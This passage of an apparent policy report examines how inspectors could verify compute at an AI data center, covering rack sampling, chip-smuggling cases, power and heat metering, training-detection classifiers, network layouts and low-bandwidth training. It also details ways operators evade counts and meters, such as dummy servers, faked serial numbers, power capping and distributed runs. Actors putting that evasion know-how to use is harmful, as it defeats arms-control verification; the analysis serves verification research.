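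The racks that inspectors sample determine which false declarations they can find. If an operator has sent chips elsewhere, some racks will contain fewer chips than listed, and inspectors can discover this by sampling the declared AI racks. If an operator is hiding computing power, it may have accelerators in racks listed as storage or networking equipment, so inspectors need to sample those racks too. Neither sample will detect accelerators in a room that the operator left off the plan.

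Any estimate of the time this takes is a rough guess. Suppose two inspectors need half an hour per rack to compare the labels with the list, open one server and read the chips' serial numbers. Each rack takes one inspector-hour. An inspector who works half of the 84 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows contributes 42 hours. Two inspectors could check 59 racks, eight could check 299, and checking all 2,500 would take about 60 inspectors. An operator would resist the larger samples, with some reason, because pulling out a server interrupts whatever it is running. In a training run that uses the whole hall, one missing server can hold up all the others.

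Those hours don't include the walk through the building, the comparison with purchase records or the search for hidden rooms. The comparison could be the slowest part if the records are abroad. Inspectors should stop all movement of equipment and then draw the sample on the spot, for instance by rolling dice in front of the operator's staff.

### What export inspectors have run into

The closest existing practice is the end-use check. The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips, and its officers sometimes visit foreign buyers to check whether the goods are at their declared location. In May 2025, the US government announced that it would sell large numbers of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and critics worried that some would end up in China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought this was easy to prevent. He said AI supercomputers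 are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an auditor could "just visit the data center and count server racks".

The ChinaTalk post that quotes Sacks's remark strongly criticizes it. Its author entered the remark into OpenAI's o3 model and published the answer, so the itemized objections are a language model's output and shouldn't be treated as testimony. Some are still sound arguments. A rack's weight doesn't matter to someone who removes the chips, and 20 kilograms of H100s, at about $30,000 each, would be worth more than $1 million. An auditor who sees closed cabinets doesn't know whether someone swapped their contents yesterday or will tomorrow. The author worried more about remote access, since a Chinese company can use chips in Abu Dhabi without removing them from their racks.

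Staffing was another objection. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, recalled that Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, said in a 2022 interview that the Commerce Department had two people in China for site visits. At the time, one list of companies the department had been unable to check included about 30 Chinese firms. At the reference site, opening 59 racks would take two inspectors about 30 of the 42 hours each could work during an 84-hour inspection.

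Dummy servers might defeat such a count. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a California server manufacturer, with conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege in court papers that, to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants filled storage sites with thousands of non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China.

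Some of the dummies from an August 2025 audit were allegedly reused in a Commerce Department inspection. In a rented warehouse, two men unpacked them, loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, moved them, and packed the dummies into the manufacturer's boxes. A surveillance camera recorded the work. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates the inspection to December 2025. According to the summary, when compliance staff put shipments on hold, one defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-center space for everything it had ordered.

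One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that his trial was set for November 2, 2026, and that the third defendant was still a fugitive. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as unproven in court. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the conduct broke its rules.

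The case shows that counting cabinets can be unreliable, but this is less of a problem at a working data center. The dummies were in a warehouse, where nobody expects a server to be switched on. At the reference site, inspectors could choose a server, ask the operator to start it and have it run their own test program, which a hollow copy would fail. Equipment still in boxes should therefore count as unverified until someone plugs it in and runs the test.

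An American official faced that problem in September 2024 at a Malaysian data center of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that was buying Nvidia chips in very large quantities. The official found some of the equipment still in its original boxes, and colleagues in Washington suspected, without conclusive evidence, that the company might ship it onward after the visit. That account comes from Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic retelling of a New York Times report. In June 2025, US agents made another on-site check, this time with the Singaporean authorities, and interviewed a Megaspeed executive. The United States did not put the company on a trade blacklist until November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

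Serial numbers are also easier to fake than they seem. According to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*, which relays December 2024 reporting by The Information and Reuters, some buyers copied the serial numbers of servers they had bought and attached them to other machines, while others changed the number that the server's operating system displayed. Five people involved in smuggling said they had got through Super Micro's inspections. They are not neutral sources, but the methods are simple enough to be believable. Inspectors should read the number on the chip itself as well as the one on the screen, and check that no number appears twice. They will miss a duplicate in another country unless inspectors there share their lists.

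The suspects in these cases mostly wanted inspectors to see chips that weren't there, but the operator of a secret training run would more likely want to hide chips. A closer parallel is the case of a New York man whom prosecutors accuse of hiring workers to replace the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the relabeling in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. A new label might fool an engineer who only read labels, but it wouldn't fool one who ran a speed test on the chip. A second man in the same group of cases allegedly helped recruit inspectors for mislabeled chips and told them not to reveal that the goods were going to China.

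These cases became public because investigators had months or years and legal powers that a visiting team would lack. They had an undercover agent, camera footage, bank transfers and the suspects' messages. The US government said in November 2026 that it had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Nobody knows how many schemes passed their checks, so we can't work out from these charges how often counting works.

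### The case for low-tech inspection

Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024, before most of these cases came to light, that physical inspection is the best available way to keep track of AI chips. Their method needs no new technology. States declare which data centers hold AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry of who owns them and where they are. Inspectors visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the chips is present. If visits are too rare to catch an operator who moves chips between inspections, the method adds security cameras and controls at the exits.

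The main alternative to a registry is a chip that proves its own location, for example by answering signals from servers around the world. If it replies to a server quickly enough, it can't be far from that server. Scher and Thiergart think a version secure enough to resist a determined state would take at least two years to develop, and replacing much of the existing stock would then take over a year. They rate a registry as highly feasible within a year, but it is politically difficult because foreign inspectors have to enter the buildings.

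They would also rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centers, only a small fraction of which are likely to hold AI chips. Accelerators also look much like other computers from a distance. They think a search for hidden buildings might work if the agreement covered only sites with more than about 50,000 chips. The reference site is twice that size, so a foreign government could plausibly have found it without a registry.

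The smuggling cases support part of this argument. A camera recorded the men with the hair dryer, and a continuous record from the factory onward would have shown the real servers leaving. But the cases also make the registry look harder to set up than the estimate of under a year suggests. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. A first count based on owners' declarations would include some dummies and miss the chips already smuggled.

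A short-notice inspection can establish much more if that first count has already happened. Inspectors who arrive with a registry can check every serial number against an independent list, and footage can show whether racks left the building after the notice. Without a registry, they have to rely on the operator's own list and whatever manufacturers and customs offices are willing to share within a few days. They can still establish what hardware is present, but would find it much harder to determine what was there a month earlier.

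### What the total leaves open

Even a perfect count would not show how the chips were used. The reference site has 216 million accelerator-hours available in ninety days. At 40% utilization, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million of them, or about a third. The operator could have used those hours for such a run or to serve customers.

Scher and Thiergart suggest instead asking the operator to account for how the chips' hours were used. Inspectors would subtract the hours shown to be lawful from the total, which they get from the chip count, and too few may remain for a forbidden run. The operator can rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP by proving lawful use of more than about two thirds of the total. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the share rises to 97%, and for 10^24 to 99.7%, which few operators could manage even if they had done nothing wrong.

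The other gap is that a model can be trained across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that if an agreement banned large runs, violators would probably spread them over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Over ninety days, one such site could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, far below a limit of 10^26, but twenty together could match the reference site. How well they could train a single model together depends on the network connections between them. The US export rule addresses this by counting linked data centers together, but someone has to know that they are linked.

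The sites don't even have to work at the same time. An operator can train a model somewhere else for months, bring the checkpoint in on a hard drive and continue training. Suppose the model had already received 4 × 10^26 FLOP abroad. Inspectors at the reference site could count every accelerator correctly, calculate a ceiling of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for the past ninety days, and still underestimate the model's total training compute by more than half.

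## Measuring power use and cooling

Accelerators turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Inspectors can therefore gauge how heavily a data center is being used by measuring the power coming in through its cables and the heat leaving through its cooling pipes, without logging in to the operator's computers. Both measurements are a good check on a chip count but much weaker evidence of what the chips were computing.

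### Estimates from satellite images

A government that asks for an inspection would probably already have a rough power figure from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists what an analyst can identify in a sharp image: transformers, rows of backup generators, the exhaust stacks of gas turbines, and the fans on cooling equipment. It also describes an Epoch AI method in which analysts count the cooling towers and chillers, use industry figures to convert the count into cooling capacity, and estimate the site's total power from that.

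The federation applied these ideas to Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 200,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's estimate ranged from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published capacity was 300 megawatts. The range is wide partly because images don't show fan speed. The same relative error at the reference site would give an estimate of 93 to 233 megawatts, or 67,000 to 167,000 accelerators. That range would support a suspicion that the site is very large, but it is too wide to test the operator's declaration.

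Local documents narrowed the estimate. The Memphis utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for a planned substation, and the study inferred that another substation of about the same size would also supply 150 megawatts. This matched a utility announcement. Overhead images can also reveal power generated on site, which no utility bills for. Photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus by April 2025, while the permits covered 15, according to the federation.

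The federation's other case, a data center under construction in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, shows how images can help date construction. The developer, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows parts of the foundations still missing, and the steel didn't look nearly finished until around August. Training can't start in a hall that has no roof, so inspectors could use such images to set the earliest possible start of a run. Once a site is operating, its exterior changes little. The federation suggests that thermal infrared satellites might help at that stage, but leaves the question to future research.

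### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage, and switchgear divides the supply among the halls, usually through batteries that keep the power on for the seconds before backup generators start. Inside a hall, distribution units feed the rows of racks. Power supplies convert alternating current to direct current for the servers and their accelerators.

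Inspectors can measure power at each of these stages. At the substation, they would probably read the utility's meter. Further in, they can clamp their own sensor around a cable, so they don't have to cut it or trust the operator's instruments. The sensor measures the current from the cable's magnetic field, and inspectors combine that reading with the voltage to calculate the power.

To compare a reading with the declared chips, they need one relation:

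total power = computing load × overhead factor

The computing load is the power used by the servers and network equipment. Multiplying it by the overhead factor, which the industry calls power usage effectiveness, adds cooling and electrical losses. If that factor is 1.2 at the reference site, the total of 140 megawatts includes a computing load of about 117 megawatts, or 1.17 kilowatts per accelerator. If each accelerator uses 700 watts at full power, as Nvidia's H200 does, the accelerators account for 70 megawatts of the computing load and the other equipment for 47. That split is realistic, since *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports that GPUs account for more than half of a server's provisioned power. Colossus, at 300 megawatts for 200,000 GPUs, comes to 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, close to the reference site's 1.4 with overhead included.

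| Where inspectors measure | Accelerators supplied | Expected reading at full load |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| One hall with its share of cooling | 5,000 | 7 megawatts |
| One rack | 40 | 47 kilowatts |
| Cables to one accelerator | 1 | 700 watts |

Suppose the operator declares only 80,000 accelerators. They should need at most 112 megawatts, so a reading of 140 megawatts leaves 28 unexplained, enough for 20,000 more accelerators. If the overhead factor were 1.1 instead of 1.2, the same 140 megawatts could power about 109,000 accelerators in total. Inspectors should therefore measure the cooling equipment's power use separately instead of accepting the operator's figure for overhead.

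A low reading is harder to interpret because chips don't have to run at full power. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026) describes training jobs on H200s with power limits from 200 to 700 watts per chip. If the reference site limited every accelerator to 200 watts and the other equipment drew as much as before, the total would fall to about 80 megawatts, the same as for about 57,000 accelerators at full power. A power reading can therefore disprove a declaration that is too low, but not one that is too high.

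Inspectors can learn more by testing a site's power use than by only observing it. They could have the operator run every declared accelerator at full power, then shut down the halls one at a time. Each shutdown should cut the site's power use by about 7 megawatts, and cooling pumps, lights and other listed equipment should account for whatever remains after the last one. A hidden room with 5,000 accelerators would add 7 megawatts to that remainder. The operator could switch the hidden room off for the test, but the site's full-load reading might then be lower than its load in earlier weeks, which the utility would have on record.

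### The heat balance

If liquid cools the servers, inspectors can check the electrical reading against the heat in the pipes:

heat removed = flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of the liquid by one degree Celsius, about 4.19 kilojoules for water. One hall at the reference site has a computing load of 5.8 megawatts. If the water leaves 10 degrees warmer than it entered, about 139 kilograms (139 liters) must flow through the hall every second. The whole site needs about 2,800 liters per second.

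Inspectors can strap an ultrasonic flow meter to the outside of a cooling-water pipe and put thermometers on the supply and return sides. If they measure the expected 139 liters per second but the water warms by 12 degrees instead of 10, the hall is producing 7 megawatts of heat, which is 1.2 megawatts more than expected. That difference would be enough for about 1,000 undeclared accelerators.

An error of half a degree in the measured temperature rise shifts the result by 5%, or 250 accelerators per hall. Many cooling loops contain glycol, and a typical mixture carries roughly 5% less heat per liter than water, so inspectors should take a sample of the coolant. Air removes part of the heat in most liquid-cooled halls, and inspectors have to measure that as well or they will underestimate the total heat.

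Comparing the metered electricity with the heat removed by the cooling system is most useful when the two disagree. If the pipes and air carry away more heat than the metered electricity could produce, the site must have another power supply, perhaps a generator or a second cable that isn't on the plans. But the coolant's temperature changes too slowly to reveal the once-a-second cycle of a training run.

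### What other companies' records add

All these readings begin after the operator has had notice. For earlier months, inspectors would want the utility's records, which the operator can't easily rewrite. Choukse and colleagues say that utilities compare planned with actual power use every 5 to 15 minutes, but the utility may not have kept those readings.

At full load, the reference site uses about 302 gigawatt-hours in ninety days. A 10^26 FLOP run would take 69 million accelerator-hours and use about 97 gigawatt-hours. If the site's electricity bills added up to only 30 gigawatt-hours, such a run would look implausible. Inspectors could also see when each block of chips probably went into service, and whether the load fell soon after the notice arrived.

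A sudden fall in power use could mean that the operator stopped a training run, but it can also have innocent causes. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes data centers that adjust their power use when demand on the grid peaks. If the operator says this caused the fall, inspectors can ask the grid company whether it requested a reduction at that time.

Fuel records cover power that never passed through the utility's meter. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, so running the reference site on diesel for one day would take about 840,000 liters, or 28 road tankers of 30,000 liters each. The fuel supplier and the trucking company would both have invoices. Gas turbines normally run on pipeline gas, which the gas company meters.

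None of these companies is independent if the host state owns or controls them. A state determined to hide a run could alter the utility's files before handing them over. It would then have to make the grid operator's data, the fuel invoices and the bank payments match within days, without any employee revealing the change. That is possible, though harder than deleting files in a single building.

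Grid records might also expose a run spread over several sites. According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), when one training job uses several campuses connected to different substations, power use at every campus rises and falls with the same training iterations. Inspectors who obtained detailed enough records from SCADA, the system grid operators use to monitor substations, could look for load changes that coincide at two sites.

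Energy records are a poor guide to the exact amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the relation

energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The operator can influence how much energy a chip uses per operation through the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied. A power meter can't separate these factors. Using measurements on Nvidia's A100, researchers calculated how much undeclared computing an operator could hide without making the energy reading look suspicious. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the machine could do at peak speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. In a less extreme case, where the cheater's schedule matched the expected energy, the figure was still at least 41%.

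The bound fell to 5.9% in the most restricted case when inspectors could also rerun the declared work under observed operating conditions. At the reference site over ninety days, 5.9% would be about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP if the A100 figures carry over. That is more than four times the EU's threshold and 46 times the ban threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Energy records can therefore support or undermine a claim that a very large run took place, but they can't show that a site stayed below a low compute limit.

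### The power swings of a training run

Inspectors can learn more from the timing of power use than from the total. Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published a power trace from a large training job on servers with H100 chips. Accelerators draw close to their maximum power while they compute, but their power can fall almost to the idle level when they stop to exchange gradients. The swings in this trace were strongest between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Power also falls when the job saves a checkpoint, and recovery from failures adds irregular ups and downs.

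Thousands of accelerators do this together, so the whole site's load rises and falls with them. *EasyRider* (2026) says a large cluster's load drops by 80 to 95% within a fraction of a second, while Kimpson and colleagues use a simulation model with a drop of about 30%. At the reference site, a 30% drop would change the computing load by about 35 megawatts. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) says the same change appears at the distribution units, the substation and the grid connection, so inspectors might be able to detect it without entering a hall.

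Inference usually produces a less regular power pattern than training. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes accelerators moving between reading prompts at high power, writing answers at lower power, and waiting. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), inference may also use smaller groups of synchronized servers, which would make the fluctuations smaller.

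Many small training jobs also produce a different power pattern from one large job. If 100 equal jobs run out of step, their power swings partly cancel, and the combined swing is only about ten times that of a single job, rather than 100 times. At the reference site, the 35-megawatt swing would shrink to 3.5 megawatts. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) examines whether jobs under a shared power limit could synchronize on their own. If they did, inspectors might mistake many lawful small jobs for one forbidden run.

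Researchers outside the companies still have few measurements. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) based its load model on published research because measurements from the newest data centers weren't public. Grid monitors had linked AI sites to oscillations near one cycle per second, though. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) has since released detailed GPU power traces, and notes that the traces used in earlier grid studies were usually isolated or unreleased.

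### Why batteries and smoothing get in the way

Choukse and colleagues published their trace because such swings can damage the grid. If the swings match a natural frequency of a turbine shaft or a long transmission line, vibrations can build up. In January 2019, a disturbance of about 200 megawatts from a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations across the grid, and a large training job could produce a bigger disturbance. Operators have good reason to smooth the load, and every smoothing method weakens the signal inspectors would look for.

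The researchers tested three methods. Their Firefly software fills the pauses with useless calculations. A feature built into Nvidia's GB200 keeps the chip's power above a chosen floor. In a simulation based on the real trace, setting the floor at 90% of rated power increased total energy use by 10.5%. The third method, which they also simulated, uses energy storage in the racks that charges while the accelerators communicate and discharges while they compute.

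Choukse and colleagues calculate that even with the GB200's power floor, each chip's power can vary by at least 20% of its rating. If the reference site used such chips at 700 watts each, this variation could total up to 14 megawatts. The chip can also hold its power at the floor for a set time after work ends, which makes it harder to tell when a job stopped. NVIDIA says these functions help the grid, where power plants may need one to 90 minutes to respond to a jump in demand.

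Storage could flatten the load at the grid connection almost entirely, so a flat load there is not evidence of cheating. Kimpson and colleagues suggest measuring between the storage and the accelerators, or on the storage itself, since it has to charge and discharge in step with the training run. This is manageable if each hall has one large battery. But Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage, and at the reference site inspectors would then have to choose which of 2,500 racks to measure.

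### Experiments in telling training from inference

Four recent studies tried to recognize training from electrical or similar readings.

| Study | Hardware | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 9 GPU models, up to 8 GPUs together | 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 930 recordings of 5 seconds | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | One H200 | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
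| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | Simulated 5-minute recordings | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that the chips report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their method needs no new equipment, but it works only if the readings are genuine, and an operator who controls the software could replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current sensor around a GPU's power cables. They recorded seventeen AI models and twenty-five other workloads, and tested their classifier on models it had not been trained on. The most recognizable sign of training was a brief drop in power when the software updates the weights.

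*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learned only what the declared work looks like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This approach depends on trustworthy reference recordings from the machine under inspection. When the recordings left out idle time, the detector's alarm was on almost the whole time the GPU was idle. When they included some training, the detector could fail to raise any alarm during hidden training. Running a known training job as a test exposes some of these failures, but not all. On a short-notice visit, inspectors would have to make the recordings after arriving, while the operator still controlled the software.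 The method is better suited to a site where inspectors made the recordings earlier and have monitored the site since.

The facility-meter study by Kimpson and colleagues comes closest to what inspectors could do from the site perimeter. Their program cuts the power record into 16-second pieces, looks for a frequency that stands out in each, and then searches for one that persists across all the pieces. It allows that frequency to drift slowly because the pace of a real run changes. The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to about a third. Utility records at 15-minute intervals are 1,800 times too coarse, so inspectors could apply the method only to the days of their visit, unless someone had installed a faster meter earlier.

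All four studies considered a hostile operator. Their detectors caught most attempts to disguise training, and disguise usually made training considerably slower or less efficient. None of the tests resembled a large cluster. The biggest machine had eight GPUs, while the reference site has 100,000, and the only facility-scale result comes from simulated data. Training on a real cluster might be easier to detect in one respect, because its GPUs pause to exchange gradients, which a single GPU doesn't do. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw of one A100 by only about 0.4%.

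Baker and colleagues say that the sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and reliable predictions of a workload's power use still need development. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of verification researchers, describes power-based classification as initial work. It also says that the coarseness of such readings is a benefit because they reveal fewer commercial secrets, which would partly answer Daley's objection.

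### False readings

Some lawful work has a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only read prompts under constant demand, and programs that send requests at fixed intervals. Hardware can also produce a rhythm. The power controller on an A100 created a pattern of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. In billing data, a fully booked inference service may look as steady as a training run, because both keep the accelerators busy around the clock.

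Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error, in which training is mistaken for inference. Most of its machines generate attempts at tasks, so a classifier can correctly label each of those machines as inference and still misidentify the job. None of the three experiments on real chips lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, so their accuracy figures don't cover it.

If the reference site divided its work as in the Olmo 3 run, 8 of every 28 servers would update the weights, and those servers would spend three quarters of their time waiting. A brief check of a randomly chosen accelerator would then catch a weight update only about 7% of the time, so inspectors would need to check 41 accelerators for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that weren't training, so the same 41 checks would produce about one false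 alarm at a site that did only inference. Inspectors could return to the flagged machines and measure for longer, but they would also need to find out where those machines send their data.

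## Tracing the network inside the building and out of it

The cables in a data center determine which machines can exchange data and how fast. A single training run on all 100,000 accelerators at the reference site needs fast connections between the site's 20 halls, while a company that only runs finished models could split the accelerators into hundreds of separate groups. Some layouts therefore make some kinds of training impractical, and inspectors can check the layout by following cables and counting switches.

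### Why training needs fast links

Pooling gradients at every step moves a lot of data between the groups of accelerators that hold copies of the model. If the model has 100 billion weights and each number in the gradient takes up two bytes, the gradient is 200 gigabytes. In a common method, the groups pass pieces of it around a ring, adding their own numbers as they go, and then send the totals around again. Each group sends nearly twice the gradient's size, or about 400 gigabytes. Engineers measure network speed in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so this is 3,200 gigabits.

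A group of 128 accelerators, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second port, can send this data in about 0.06 seconds. Over one shared 1-gigabit-per-second line, sending it would take 53 minutes, and the accelerators would sit idle for that time after computing for about a second.

With fast links, chips spend almost no time waiting for data. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an Nvidia test on a model with 2 trillion weights. Nvidia's software schedules a separate transfer for each matrix multiplication, so the chips can compute while data is moving. When Nvidia tripled the cluster from 4,096 to 12,288 accelerators, it ran 2.95 times as fast. At 13 × 10^18 FLOP per second, the larger cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 21 hours.

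### From the rack to the street

Inspectors would find several overlapping networks. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by the Substack author nacicankaya, describes the main ones.

| Network | What it joins | What inspectors would see |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a server or rack | Accelerators that work on one copy of a model | Copper cables, at most 3 to 5 meters long |
| Compute fabric | Servers and racks | Switches and thick bundles of optical fiber |
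| Storage network | Servers and the disks that hold training data and checkpoints | Sometimes separate switches, sometimes shared ones |
| Management and customer network | Servers, staff and outside users | Ordinary network equipment |
| External lines | The building and the outside world | A few fibers that pass through a wall |

There is no standard layout, and some operators run two of these networks through the same switches. Inspectors also can't always treat one rack as one group of GPUs. In Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio, the older machines form groups of 72 GPUs that each span two racks, while the newer ones fit 72 in one rack, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. A second network joins these groups within a building, and a third joins the buildings.

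To check the operator's network plan, inspectors would pick an accelerator and follow its cable to the first switch. They would count how many of that switch's ports lead down to accelerators and how many lead up to other switches, then repeat this at the next layer. Each end of a fiber plugs into an optical module, a part about the size of a finger that converts electrical signals to light. Its label usually gives its speed. Inspectors can then calculate how much data can flow between two halves of the cluster:

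bandwidth between halves = links crossing from one half to the other × speed of each link

Inspectors should measure capacity at the network layer with the fewest links, because the whole training job has to wait for traffic through that layer. Counting fibers isn't enough, since one pair can carry many signals at different wavelengths. Inspectors can tell how many from the equipment at both ends.

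### The reference site wired in two ways

In the first layout, the reference site is a single cluster. Each accelerator has a 400-gigabit port, and three layers of 128-port switches connect all of them, with the same total bandwidth between layers. This takes about 3,900 switches and 300,000 cables.

The second layout divides the site into islands of 128 accelerators, a size that Scher and Thiergart use as an example. They suggest fast links inside each island and an external connection with enough capacity for a text service's tokens but not for training gradients. This layout requires physical access and monitoring but no access to the operator's code. The reference site would have 781 islands, with 32 accelerators left over. Each island is assumed to have one switch and a 1-gigabit external line.

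| | Single cluster | Islands of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches in the compute fabric | 3,900 | 781 |
| Optical modules, if every cable is fiber | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Bandwidth between halves, in gigabits per second | 20,000,000 | 390 |
| Time to pool gradients for 100 billion weights | 0.06 seconds | 53 minutes |
| Largest ordinary training run in ninety days | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |

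The 1-gigabit line has far more capacity than an island needs to serve text. If every accelerator generates 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, and prompts are ten times as long as answers, an island needs about 45 megabits per second, less than a twentieth of the line's capacity.

Inspectors could easily misread a layout between these extremes, in which each hall has fast links inside but only 80 cables leading out, instead of the 5,000 it would have in the single cluster. Such a site could still run one ordinary training job across all its halls, even though it looks divided into 20 parts. The accelerators in each hall can add up their gradients first and send out only the total. For a 100-billion-weight model, 80 cables at 400 gigabits per second can carry that total in about a tenth of a second.

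### What the islands rule out

In the island layout, ordinary training has to stay within 128 accelerators. At 40% utilization, an island would take 226 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the ban threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors who confirmed this layout could therefore rule out a large pre-training run of the usual kind, as long as the cabling had not changed in the past ninety days.

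They could not rule out 781 separate small runs or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the machines that write attempts only need new weights from time to time. Sending 200 gigabytes of weights to an island over its 1-gigabit line takes 27 minutes, or about a minute if only 2% of the weights have changed. One island could calculate the updates while many others wrote attempts, but the updating island would limit the run. If it used every attempt once, the whole run would come to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in ninety days, not counting any pre-training already done elsewhere.

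The more serious gap is a family of training methods that pool results far less often than once per step.

### Training with slow connections

One of the best-known of these methods is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends only the difference between its weights before and after those steps. A central program or the sites themselves combine the differences, and every site continues training from the result. Rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes reduces the traffic further.

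*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. They exchanged updates every 30 steps. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens in a conventional cluster. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, and the researchers say the comparison isn't fully controlled.

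Google tested a newer version on its own machines. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight groups of machines spread across the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one data center. Ordinary training over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower, although the researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived because a real project would reserve more bandwidth in advance. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

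The table gives the share of time accelerators spent computing instead of waiting for data. This differs from utilization, which also reflects how efficiently they compute.

| Training | Weights | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | 94.5% of time computing |
| INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run | 10 billion | Internet, about 14 participants | 82.1% of time computing |
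| Google, real run | 12 billion | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | About as fast as in one data center |
| Google, simulation of eight data centers | 5 billion | 0.84 gigabits per second | 95% of time computing |
| Ordinary training, same simulation | 5 billion | 198 gigabits per second | 95% of time computing |

The 94.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the stated connection speeds. In that run, each participant sent one in every 64 changes, at 14 bits each, so an update came to about 16 gigabits. Uploading one update and downloading 19 at those speeds would take about 12 minutes, but Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds. With a 12-minute wait after every 20 minutes of computing, the participants would spend about 62% of the time computing. The reported time would be more plausible if the speed limit applied to each GPU rather than to each group of eight. Even 62% would be acceptable to a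 state that wanted to hide a run.

Evidence on quality comes mostly from small models. Douillard and colleagues found results close to those of ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* reports more mixed results for a small language model trained on two machines. Pooling every 128 steps made its predictions slightly worse, and pooling every 512 steps made them worse still.

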